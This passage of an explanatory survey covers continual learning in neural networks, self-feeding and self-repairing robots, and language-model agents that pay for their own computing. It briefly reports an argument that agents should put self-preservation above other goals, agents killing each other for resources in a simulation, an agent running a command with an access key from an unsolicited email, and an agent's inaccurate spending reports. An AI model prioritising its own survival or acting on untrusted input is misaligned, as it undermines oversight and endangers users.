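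## Learning throughout a lifetime

A robot that has learned to limp on a broken leg will need its old gait again once somebody repairs the leg. If it learned to limp by changing the weights of its neural network, the old gait may be gone. This loss of old skills when a network learns new ones is called catastrophic forgetting. An agent that has to adapt all its life needs to avoid both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, in which a network that learns for long enough can gradually become less able to learn anything new.

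### Forgetting in a network with one weight

The simplest possible network multiplies its input x by a single weight w. Suppose it first learns the task y = 2x. Training adjusts the weight to reduce the squared error, and stops at w = 2, where the error is zero. Then the task changes to y = −x. If each training step halves the distance to the new answer, the errors at x = 1 are:

| Steps on the new task | w | Squared error, new task | Squared error, old task |
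|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.56 | 5.06 |
| 3 | −0.63 | 0.14 | 6.89 |
| Many | −1 | 0 | 9 |

The network now outputs −1 where the old task requires 2, so its error is 3 and its squared error is 9. Training did not prevent this because the old task was no longer part of the calculation.

Researchers described the same effect in larger networks in 1989. As *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) explains, the changes that reduce the error on a new task often increase it on old ones, and forgetting gets worse as the number of tasks and the differences between them grow. But unlike a network with one weight, a large network usually has spare weights, so it could in principle do both the old and new tasks.

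### Losing the ability to learn

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of plasticity loss. The researchers used photographs in 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. They trained the network on 1,200 images per task, then tested it on 200 new images from the same two categories. Forgetting could not affect the score, because they never retested it on old tasks. The tasks also got no harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

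The networks got up to 88 per cent of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse. This decline happened with many network designs and training settings.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps. With a standard learning algorithm, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. On a constant floor, a robot's data still changes as it learns, because its behaviour affects what it experiences.

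Large language models were too expensive for such a study in 2024. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) later tested small ones, with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They repeatedly trained each model on eight languages in turn, and after each cycle measured how quickly a copy of it learned Vietnamese. Training on the other languages generally helped at first, but every model eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese, the smallest after one cycle and an 83-million-parameter model after seven.

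By the study's fitted formula, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, and a model with 7 billion parameters would start to decline after about 9 trillion tokens (pieces of text). This estimate is a long extrapolation from 314 million parameters, and the measured effects were small, so the study doesn't show that today's largest models have a practical problem.

Sudden change makes plasticity loss worse. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) compared abrupt changes of task with gradual ones, for example by shifting the correct labels of images a little at a time. Plasticity loss was substantially lower when the change was gradual. Their explanation is that a network can follow a good solution that moves slowly, whereas a sudden change can leave it stuck at a poor one. A robot should therefore cope better with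 a floor that wears smooth over a year than with a move to a new house. But making change gradual does not fully prevent plasticity loss, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found it in three small models trained on an unchanging mixture of languages.

Nobody knows precisely what causes the loss of plasticity. In Dohare and colleagues' networks, many units became almost inactive, the weights grew, and the remaining units became too similar. The language models showed some of the same signs, but none reliably matched the decline. The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, yet its share of inactive units stopped growing after the fifth cycle.

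### Four remedies

**Replaying old data** means mixing examples from earlier tasks into the training for a new one. For example, suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its old task is to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 0), and it has learned to do this with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. Its new task is to answer −1 when the inputs are (1, 1). Training on the new task alone lowers both weights by 1.5, to 0.5 and −1.5, so the answer to the old task drops from 2 to 0.5. Training with replay leads to w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −3, which solves both tasks. The drawback is that the agent has to store old examples and keep training on them for as long as it lives.

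**Protecting important weights** gets the same result in this example without storing old examples. The designer adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to old tasks, so that training minimises

error on the new task + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The old task doesn't depend on w₂, because its second input is 0, so training can leave w₁ unchanged and move w₂ to −3. But the more tasks a network protects, the fewer weights it has left for learning. In the network with one weight, replay and protection can at best reach a compromise, such as w = 0.5, which gives a squared error of 2.25 on both tasks.

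**Refreshing idle units** addresses loss of plasticity rather than forgetting. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score u of how much each unit contributes:

new u = 0.99 × old u + 0.01 × |output of the unit| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights).

From time to time, the method picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros prevent the new unit from disturbing what the network already does. They also give it a score of zero, so the method exempts new units from replacement until they have had time to become useful. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

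Ashby's homeostat also used random changes, but it could throw away a good setting along with a bad one. Continual backpropagation randomises only the parts that contribute least, so it keeps its partial successes. It did best in the photograph experiment, and with a slight penalty on large weights, it let the walking robot keep most or all of its ability to learn. The penalty alone helped in many cases. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest using such methods in language models but did not test this. Their 12-million-parameter model gives reason to doubt that replacing idle units would be enough.

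**Switching sub-networks by context** imitates neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how strongly neurons respond to their inputs. In the artificial version, a second network reads a cue about the current situation and turns parts of the main network up or down. Suppose the output is

(g₁w₁ + g₂w₂)x,

where the cue sets g₁ to 1 and g₂ to 0 for the task y = 2x, and the reverse for y = −x. A weight that is switched off has no effect on the error, so training leaves it alone. The network learns w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 and does both tasks perfectly. In 2017, Velez and Clune used a form of artificial neuromodulation to eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple networks. The method depends on having a cue that tells the tasks apart, which an agent in an unfamiliar place may lack.

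### Internal state as a stable context

Lee and colleagues propose that the agent's internal state could provide this cue. They call it a "universal and valuable context". It is universal because an agent can still sense its own charge and temperature after everything around it has changed, and valuable because these variables determine its reward. If a low charge always activates the same sub-network, the agent can learn how to cool down without overwriting what it knows about finding power.

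Studies of fruit flies cited by Lee and colleagues give this some biological support. In these studies, hunger affected both how flies formed memories of food and how they retrieved them. A hungry fly has more use for such memories than a well-fed one, so it makes sense for its internal state to guide what it recalls.

Internal state can distinguish tasks only when they go with different needs. If a robot's network should output 2x for an input x when the robot is low on charge, and −x when it is hot, the robot's internal state indicates which rule to use. But if the rule changes because somebody has moved the robot to another house, the robot may be equally low on charge in both houses, so its internal state won't indicate which rule applies. It would also need an external cue, or some way to infer from experience which house it is in.

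Researchers have tested parts of the proposal separately. Agents can learn from rewards based on internal state, and context-dependent switching can reduce forgetting. Lee and colleagues also cite a study that found stable context helps networks that learn how to learn. They report no experiment in which internal state serves as the context that prevents forgetting. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a similar proposal, also says only that such agents "may" or "could" benefit in changing environments. Lee's team has built EVAAA, a virtual survival world. According to a press release, AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, researchers can use it to test whether internal state gives agents a stable reference when their surroundings change.

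### Adapting without changing any weights

An agent can also adapt to a change while its weights stay fixed. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) demonstrated this with a simulated agent whose only need was energy. At each step it could rest or try one of three food sources. Only one source had food, and it delivered a portion 90 per cent of the time. The food's location had a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step.

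The agent's energy had a setpoint of 0. It fell by 0.05 per step and rose by 0.12 with each portion of food, and the agent died if its energy went below −1 or above 1. An agent that kept trying sources at random would lose 0.014 per step on average and starve after about 70 steps. One that always chose the right source would gain 0.058 per step and die of overeating after about 17. To reach the maximum lifespan of 2,000 steps, the agent had to find the food about 20 times and rest when it had eaten enough.

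Yoshida used a recurrent network, in which the activity at one step feeds into the next:

activity now = f(previous activity, sensed energy, last action; W).

Training adjusted the weights, W, over many lifetimes, with the fall in drive as the reward. Yoshida then froze the weights and tested how long the agent survived. The agent soon reached the maximum lifespan, and it changed its choices when the food moved.

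The frozen network could do this because its activity carries information from one step to the next. If energy rises by 0.07 after the agent tries source 2, the food is there. If it falls by 0.05, the agent may just have been unlucky. If the agent was sure of the source beforehand, the chance that the food has moved is about 9 per cent after one failure and about 92 per cent after three in a row. A network that survives for long in this world has to do something like this calculation, though not necessarily with explicit probabilities.

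The weights of Yoshida's agent store the general skill of finding food, and its activity stores the food's current location, so a new location does not overwrite the skill. An agent that learned by changing its weights would have to weaken its preference for source 2 in order to prefer source 3, and reverse the change if the food came back. The evolved robots that recovered from swapped vision did change their connections during their lifetimes. Yoshida's agent, however, loses the location it has learned when its activity is reset. It can also be expected to handle only the kinds of change included in its training, so training on food that moves would not prepare it for food that becomes poisonous.

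The experiment's comparison provides limited evidence about internal sensing, because the agent that failed to survive for long could also sense its energy. That agent did not receive its own last action as an input, so it could not easily tell which source had fed it. An agent that received the reward directly learned faster than the one that had to infer it from its energy. The experiment supports part of Horibe and Yoshida's hypothesis, since exploration developed from the need to stay alive, without a bonus for novelty, but it doesn't show that the agent would explore when it had no need to.

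### How language-model agents adapt

Most language-model agents in 2026 also adapt with fixed weights. The context window, the text the model can take into account at once, holds what they have recently read and done. They can also write notes to files and retrieve them later, as the agents on the simulated island did and OpenLife's agents do. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) compares both methods with learning in the weights, which gives the most stable recall. Notes are easy to update and easy for people to inspect, but the agent has to find the right one before it can use it.

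In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared adapting an agent through its context with adapting it through its weights. They gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in a code library, operating file-handling apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing database queries. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. They updated the weights with a form of reinforcement learning that favours what the model did in its better attempts at a task.

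| How the agent adapted | Average success |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 28.8 per cent |
| Weight updates only | 37.0 per cent |
| Past attempts in context only | 49.4 per cent |
| Both | 51.6 per cent |

Most of the improvement came from context. Adding weight updates to the best context method gained only about 2 percentage points. The agent also made 16 graded attempts at a time, and few users would provide that much grading.

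With past attempts in its context, the agent looked things up less often because it already knew the environment, but it also skipped checks that each new task needed. In one run, the agent didn't test a query before submitting an answer in any of its 16 attempts at the last database task. Adding weight updates restored much of this checking.

Updating weights may be better for changing habits than for storing facts. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), researchers updated models' weights on a long document and then showed the models only the end of it. The updates recovered none of the accuracy the models had lost by not seeing the rest. This result is for one fast way of updating weights, and slower training can teach a model facts.

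### When written memories go wrong

Many agents save space by condensing their experience into short lessons, which they revise as they go. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that repeated revision can make an agent perform worse. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without a memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, revising the lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 53 per cent of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

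They also let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps, with four different models:

| Model | Correct without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped every model at first. By the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 was still doing better than without it.

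Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three kinds of mistake. Agents combine experiences that don't belong together, fit lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples, and leave out the conditions under which a lesson applies. For example, the note "Turn left to reach the charger" is misleading without "from the kitchen". This differs from catastrophic forgetting because the tasks stay the same and the lessons become distorted rather than lost.

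They advise keeping the original records and summarising only when there is good reason to. They compare this with a theory of human memory in which one system quickly stores single experiences and another slowly extracts general patterns. In *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, Xu and Wang (2026) likewise found that an agent did best with both stored records and written skills. It succeeded at 63 per cent of simulated household tasks with both, 60 per cent with records alone and 51 per cent with skills alone.

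Keeping every record isn't a lasting solution, because the records grow without limit. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), as records accumulate, agents retrieve more irrelevant material, and lessons from old tasks can interfere with new ones. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing memory-based agents can also suffer catastrophic forgetting, even though their weights never change.

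Long sequences of work remain difficult for agents. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 combinations of model and agent software on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. All the agents had fixed weights and could carry notes forward. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks. These figures measure completed work rather than learning. They also understate what the agents could do, because an agent that failed one level could not attempt the later ones.

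Even an accurate note can become wrong when the world changes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, treats this as the central problem for agents that adapt through context, because they must work out which parts of their context still describe the world. Yoshida's agent could detect that its food had moved because its energy kept falling. A language-model agent with no internal variables has to detect changes from something else, such as a failed test or a user's complaint.

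## Building bodies that feed and repair themselves

Outdated notes can make a language-model agent fail a task, but this doesn't damage the computer it runs on. Similarly, when the energy of Yoshida's simulated foraging agent left its permitted range, the program ended that life and could start another. Some researchers therefore think an agent can have needs of its own only if it has a body that can really run down or break.

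The neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should put self-preservation above its other goals and regulate its body as organisms do. Engineers usually try to make robots tough, but Man and Damasio want soft, vulnerable ones. A robot may be unable to detect a dent in its steel arm, whereas a soft skin full of sensors can detect when it tears. They suggest that such machines could have something equivalent to feelings and would work better across a range of environments. The paper doesn't test either prediction.

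### When damage makes repair harder

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines vulnerability more exactly. A body is vulnerable if its internal state affects the agent's ability to regulate that state, so looking after itself gets harder as the agent's condition worsens.

A small model shows why this matters. Let h be the condition of a robot's body, from 0 (broken) to 1 (perfect). Suppose wear costs the robot 0.05 per hour, and it can repair 0.1 × h per hour, because a damaged arm works more slowly. Then

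change in h per hour = 0.1h − 0.05.

At h = 0.6 the robot improves by 0.01 per hour. At h = 0.4 it gets worse by 0.01 in the first hour, and by more in each hour after that. Once h falls below 0.5 the robot can no longer recover, although it still works reasonably well at that level. If it could repair 0.1 per hour in any condition, it could recover from anything short of complete failure. The designer of a vulnerable robot therefore has to make it act long before it reaches its fatal limit.

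In one of Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent's energy has a setpoint of 0 and falls by 0.001 per step. Below −0.7 the agent can't move, and at −1 the run ends. An agent that eats nothing loses the ability to move after 700 steps, and only a partner that brings it food within the next 300 steps can save it.

This agent meets Yoshida and Man's definition of vulnerability only because a line of code stops it from moving, whereas a physical robot with a flat battery stops without such a rule.

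### Electricity from flies

Robot builders have worked more on energy than on any other bodily need. Valenzo and colleagues point out that few studies address other needs, such as keeping an engine intact.

According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, the Slugbot that roboticists in Bristol developed in 2000 could find and catch slugs, but its methane fuel cell was never going to produce enough energy to run it. The roboticists then turned to microbial fuel cells, which *Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, describes. Such a cell has two compartments separated by a membrane. In one, bacteria digest food, releasing electrons and hydrogen ions. The electrons collect on an electrode and flow through a wire to the other compartment, powering a circuit on the way. The hydrogen ions pass through the membrane and combine with the electrons and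 oxygen from the air to form water.

The bacteria use most of the energy themselves, so the current is tiny. In EcoBot-II, the second robot in the series, each cell supplied about 20 microwatts on average. A ten-watt light bulb uses about 60,000 times as much power as the robot's eight cells supplied together. The robots therefore stored energy in capacitors, moved for a few seconds, and stopped to charge again.

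| Robot | Food | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| EcoBot-I | Sugar | Moved for 2 seconds after every 30 seconds of charging |
| EcoBot-II | Flies, rotten fruit, prawn shells | Covered about 2 metres in 11 days on eight flies |
| EcoBot-III | Sewage sludge | Fed itself for 7 days |

EcoBot-I depended on ferricyanide, which its cells used up, and its own by-products eventually poisoned it. EcoBot-II used oxygen from the air instead, and its bacteria, which came from sewage, could digest all of a housefly except parts of the wings and legs. It moved towards light, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. But the experimenters put a fly in each cell themselves, and moistened the electrodes with artificial seawater daily for about the first five days.

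### What a fly pays for

Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, published enough measurements of EcoBot-II to work out its energy budget. The first four rows below are their averages, and the others follow by division:

| | Half-metre run | Run until exhausted |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 6.2 hours | 264 hours |
| Number of moves | 42 | 150 |
| Distance | 0.5 m | 2 m |
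| Energy supplied by the cells | 2.67 J | 9.5 J |
| Energy per hour | 0.43 J | 0.036 J |
| Energy per metre | 5.3 J | 4.8 J |
| Charging time per metre | 12 hours | 132 hours |

The cost per metre includes the temperature readings and radio messages, since the robot did everything in the same burst. It is nearly the same in both columns, but the energy supply is twelve times lower in the long run, presumably because the flies were running out. (Melhuish and colleagues also write that the robot moved about every 14 minutes for 12 days. That would be more than 1,200 moves, whereas their results table records 150.)

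If the robot had to travel half a metre a day to find food, the trip would use about 6 hours' worth of energy at the rate of the half-metre run, leaving 18 hours' worth for about 120 more bursts of activity, such as reporting the temperature. At the average rate of the long run, the same trip would use nearly three days' energy, so the robot couldn't make it every day even if it did no other work.

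Each fly supplied about 1.2 joules, enough to move the robot 25 centimetres. The robot would have to find a fly every 25 centimetres just to keep going, not counting the energy needed to catch one. Each fly contained about 88 joules, but the robot used only 1.35 per cent of that. In bench tests lasting four weeks, the same type of cell converted about 15 per cent. At that efficiency, a fly would take the robot nearly 3 metres, and foraging would start to look possible in a place with plenty of flies.

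Eating also uses energy. Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots*, designed a floating robot with a soft mouth that lets in dirty water. They expected each mouthful to provide about 5 joules. Opening and closing the mouth took only 0.2 joules of mechanical work, but an ordinary motor wasted most of its electricity and drew 5.59 joules, more than the mouthful would provide. They then selected more efficient motors.

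### A robot with a gut

The robot EcoBot-III collected its own food and water and got rid of its own waste. It moved along a steel track in a temperature-controlled enclosure, between a supply of liquid food and a supply of tap water. A stomach stirred and digested the food, and a pump sent the digested food to 48 fuel cells. Once a day another pump squeezed the undigested remains into a litter tray. *The Engineer* gives the maximum sustainable output of each cell as 50 watts, which must be a misprint for 50 microwatts. At that rate, the 48 cells would together produce about 2.4 milliwatts.

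In *EcoBot-III*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) report that the robot ran for seven days before a mechanical failure required human intervention. A review, *Microbial fuel cells*, counts it as the first self-sustaining robot of this kind. That is fair in terms of energy, though foraging was easy because the enclosure always had food in the same place. The robot also had little energy for anything else. During the test it gathered food only to power further foraging, and Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) reports that it used just one per cent of the chemical energy in its food.

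EcoBot-III comes closer to being precarious than a battery-powered robot. If it stops feeding its bacteria, they will eventually starve, and recharging the capacitors will not bring them back. But this applies only to its living part, not to its wheels, pumps and circuits.

Progress since then has been modest. Philamore, Rossiter and colleagues (2015) built *Row-bot*, a swimming robot whose single fuel cell produced more energy than the robot needed to refuel, but they demonstrated the power supply and the swimming separately. A more recent review, *Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells*, still gives the three EcoBots and an earlier sugar-powered machine as its robot examples. *Bioelectricity harvesting from microorganism* reviews the use of fungi to power small robots and calls the lack of a suitable long-lasting, renewable power source a central obstacle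 to using these robots outside the laboratory.

### Robots that take parts from their surroundings

EcoBot-III could take in more food but couldn't replace its broken pump. The robots in *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) can grow and replace parts by picking up modules, but they can't digest anything.

Researchers have set two criteria for what they call robot metabolism. A robot must grow using its own physical abilities, with no help except from robots made of the same components. It may receive only energy and material from outside, and the material must be in the form of robots or robot parts.

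Their module is a bar that weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Each end holds a magnet that attaches to other bars at almost any angle and retracts to let go. One bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three can form a triangle, which can steer around obstacles, and six can form a tetrahedron, which moves by toppling over. The researchers tried four kinds of task:

| Task | Result |
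|---|---|
| Grow from six separate bars into a tetrahedron, then add a seventh as a walking stick | Worked, but folding the flat shape into a tetrahedron needed dozens of attempts |
| Re-form after crawling off a 30 cm ledge and coming apart | Worked at least once for each of three shapes, with several failures |
| Drop a "dead" bar and use a replacement | Worked |
| Help other bars to form a tetrahedron by lifting them | Worked 3 times in 10, after many trials of other set-ups |

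The tetrahedron grew by adding a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a downhill slope. It covered less ground with each step but took a step every 16 seconds instead of every 36.

A person at a keyboard controlled every physical experiment, either by commanding individual bars or by starting prepared scripts for crawling and toppling. The researchers had found in simulation that the flat shape folds up more easily if it crawls off a ledge and leans against an obstacle, so they built a course with both. They adjusted the course over 37 attempts, and the shape first folded into a tetrahedron on the sixth attempt after the final adjustment. The bars are programmed to let go when their batteries run low, but when the researchers tested replacing a dead bar, the operator triggered the release once the robot had attached itself to a new one.

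None of this breaks the two criteria, which rule out physical help but don't specify who controls the robot. The experiments are good evidence that such bodies can grow and recover, but they provide no evidence that a robot could notice it needs a part, find one and work out how to attach it. Wyder and colleagues plan to add sensors and learned controllers, which they expect will be hard to transfer from simulation to real robots.

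Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs without an operator, in which the bars received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat six-bar shape appeared in 44.3 per cent of runs, helped by starting positions that favoured it, but no tetrahedron appeared. They argue that one would have appeared with more runs, since their operator eventually made one. That is possible, but the operator was trying to make one, while the simulated commands were random. With no tetrahedron in 2,000 runs, the chance per run could be as high as about 0.15 per cent, which would mean one in roughly 220 hours, but it could also be thousands of times smaller. The simulation is also only a rough guide to the real bars. A simulated triangle crawled about six times as far per cycle as a real one, which kept sliding back.

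### What a cell does that these machines do not

| | Energy from its surroundings | Replaces its parts | Makes its parts and controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoBot-II | After people load the food | No | No |
| EcoBot-III | Yes, from fixed supplies | No | No |
| Robots made of bars | Only the charge in modules they pick up | Yes, with ready-made modules | No |
| A bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wyder and colleagues compare their modules to the roughly 20 amino acids from which living things build their proteins. The comparison works in that a few standard parts can form many shapes. But each bar contains motors, batteries and electronics, none of which the robots can make, and its materials cost more than 200 dollars. If the factory closed, the robots could take bars from each other for a while, but they would eventually run out of working ones. A cell takes in simple substances and builds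 its own machinery from them, including the machinery that controls the building. The bacteria inside the EcoBots do this too, but they build only more bacteria, not the robots' wheels or circuits.

Enactivists and Jaeger consider this difference decisive, because they derive an organism's goals from the fact that it produces itself. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, takes a similar view but emphasizes energy more. Hossaini adopts the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of an autonomous agent as a self-producing system that captures energy, does work with it and can reproduce. Hossaini also warns against mistaking simulated versions of these traits for real drives, and argues that information alone doesn't make an agent, since a virus carries genetic information but is inert outside a cell, whereas a bacterium processes energy and acts on its surroundings.

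Capturing energy and producing oneself are separate abilities, though Hossaini at one point treats them as the same. A solar-powered Mars rover captures energy from sunlight but makes none of its own parts. EcoBot-III gets its energy from sludge and also makes none of its own parts. If self-production is what makes an agent's goals its own, a robot that feeds itself is only part of the way to having its own goals.

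Engineers can reply that their robots don't need to reproduce. Melhuish and colleagues cite Kauffman's definition too, but want robots that meet it "without the burden of self-reproduction". They have in mind machines for places such as sewers or the sea, where sunlight is unavailable and nobody can change a battery. The owner of a sewer robot wants it to keep clearing blockages and doesn't need it to build another robot. Wyder and colleagues expect robots to become too numerous and complex for people to maintain, but even their solution assumes that something will keep supplying modules.

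For practical purposes the engineers are right, because a robot can be self-sufficient for years if it can get energy and fit spare parts. To get past its seventh day, EcoBot-III needed only a spare pump and some way to fit it. But the engineers' reply doesn't answer the enactivists' argument, because it concerns how long a machine keeps working and not whose goals it serves. EcoBot-III needs food, but its designers decided how it would respond to that need, so it stays at grade 3 on the scale of autonomy.

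## Running language-model agents on a budget they must earn

A language-model agent needs computing time to keep running, as EcoBot-III needed sludge, and computing time costs money. Usually a company or a user pays, and the agent stops when they stop paying. Some researchers have instead given agents a sum to cover their computing and left them to earn more, so money takes the place of food.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for surviving in this way as

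E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries.

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs over the same period come from running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, making payments and repeating failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition no longer needs a sponsor, but its host can still switch it off, however much money it has. For the same reason, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it a misconception that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent autonomous.

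*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far, and reports on six agents that had been running on the open internet for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026. Two of the researchers, Masumori and Ikegami, had already seen language-model agents kill one another for resources in a simulated world (*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, 2025). The OpenLife agents had real accounts and tools and a real budget, and the researchers counted an agent as dead when the budget was spent.

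### How the agents worked

The agents ran on four families of model. Sami and uro used Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro, me used GPT-5.4, and nyx used Gemma 4, a smaller model on a local computer. All continuity between sessions comes from the surrounding software, which the researchers built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents. Each agent goes through roughly this cycle:

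1. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent, even if nobody has sent it a message.
2. The software loads the files in which the agent has described who it is and how it should act, along with news of its messages, its wallet and the outside world.
3. The agent does what it chooses, such as writing, running code or talking to the other agents. Each call to the model reduces its budget.
4. Background processes store what happened, judge how it turned out and propose changes to the files.
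5. The next session starts from the revised files.

The memory is a graph. Each node is a statement, and each link has a type, such as "caused" or "came before", and a strength. The language model uses the meaning of two statements to determine whether to link them and how strongly, so it can connect the submission of a paper with its later rejection even if the two records share few words. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's graph had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links, and one of its clusters was about failed attempts to make money.

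Masumori and colleagues tested this memory on twelve questions, using a language model to score the answers. Answers from the graph scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance, against 2.36 for a method that gave the model an index of the whole memory. With so few questions, that difference could easily be chance. The saving in tokens is more convincing, because the graph used about 700 per question and the index about 20,000. This saving would leave an agent that pays for its own computation more money for other tasks.

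OpenLife also replaces reinforcement learning's numerical reward with written judgements. One process divides recent activity into actions and outcomes, and the language model comments on each. Another turns lessons that recur in several episodes into changes to the agent's policy file, which the agent may follow or ignore. Masumori and colleagues argue that the open world has no fixed objective, and that reducing the comments to a single score would reintroduce one. They have not yet measured whether the method improves the agents' behaviour.

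Yet the agents did have one number that mattered to their survival, their balance. A designer could have computed a drive from it, much as one can from a robot's battery level. Unlike a balance, written comments can record that a failed bid taught the agent something. But they also let an agent count an unsold essay as a success.

### What the agents earned

Each agent started with $600, and the researchers meant to let it run until the money was gone. None earned enough to continue, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. An agent that spends its daily allowance no longer stops for good. It pauses until seven the next morning, Tokyo time, according to sami's blog post *What $15 a Day Buys You* (published as samiopenlife).

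Around day 79, sami collected some of its essays into a short book, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. Masumori and colleagues count the sale as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own. The $5 equaled eight hours of the basic income.

The blog also mentions an earlier $50, from a client who wanted a bot in the second week. Masumori and colleagues leave this job out, perhaps because their count excludes work they assigned. The agent's bookkeeping is unreliable in any case. The $2,370 in samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* is just 79 days at $30 a day, but on the terms the researchers describe, sami could have spent only about $1,155 by mid-June.

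Sales have continued slowly. By 12 August sami had sold eleven copies of four volumes for $55 (samiopenlife, *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*), which equalled about 6 per cent of its $900 basic income over the same 60 days. One reader had bought three of the first six copies (samiopenlife, *What It's Like When the Third One Sells*, 2026). The agent also depended on Masumori to set up the storefront and the payments for the fourth volume.

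### Adapting to losses

The first threat to the budget of sami, a language-model agent, was its own timer, which woke it every five minutes. In *$600 to Live* (2026), sami openlife describes a night when it woke more than 40 times, read its diary to find out who it was, found nothing to do and went back to sleep. This used 85 cents of its one-dollar daily budget.

On the third day, the researchers lengthened the interval to 24 hours and told the agent to set its own alarms. The agent then chose a name and rewrote its description of itself as a letter to the next self to wake up. Masumori and colleagues see this as evidence that a threat to an agent's survival can reorganise how it describes itself. That may be so, but people removed the threat by changing the timer. The agent's own alarms failed 52 times in the first week (sami openlife, *Week 1*, 2026).

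Each waking costs an agent a fixed amount, so many short sessions waste the budget, while long gaps mean missed messages and opportunities. By the fourth day, the agent sami estimated that each waking cost 73 cents, so 14 sessions used up half its daily budget. At that price, waking every five minutes would have cost $210 a day. The researchers later let the agents set the interval.

Failed sales led to larger changes. Posting in bulk attracted few readers, and one respondent dismissed the results as "slop". Two publishing sites closed sami's accounts, a third limited how often it could post, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. Masumori and colleagues report that the agents began to favour writing that only they could produce over quantity, and relationships over broadcasting.

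It is hard to tell how much of this the agents worked out for themselves. On day 4, with 17 articles published, sami planned to write fewer and better ones, but by day 6 it had written 29. Then a person advised it to stop summarising the news and write about itself. The resulting article got more than 200 views, whereas its news summaries had got three at most. According to sami openlife's *Day 6*, the agent also began looking for paid programming work after somebody called it complacent. Responding sensibly to advice is useful in an agent, but these changes are weaker evidence of adaptivity than changes prompted by the losses alone.

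The clearest case of learning from a mistake began when Liv received an unsolicited email containing an access key for an online service and used the key to run a command before checking who had sent it. Nothing serious happened, but the agents then began to record a level of trust for each contact and to check results instead of accepting claims. When one of them exposed a fraudulent marketplace for freelance work, it flagged the site for the others so they didn't each have to discover the fraud themselves.

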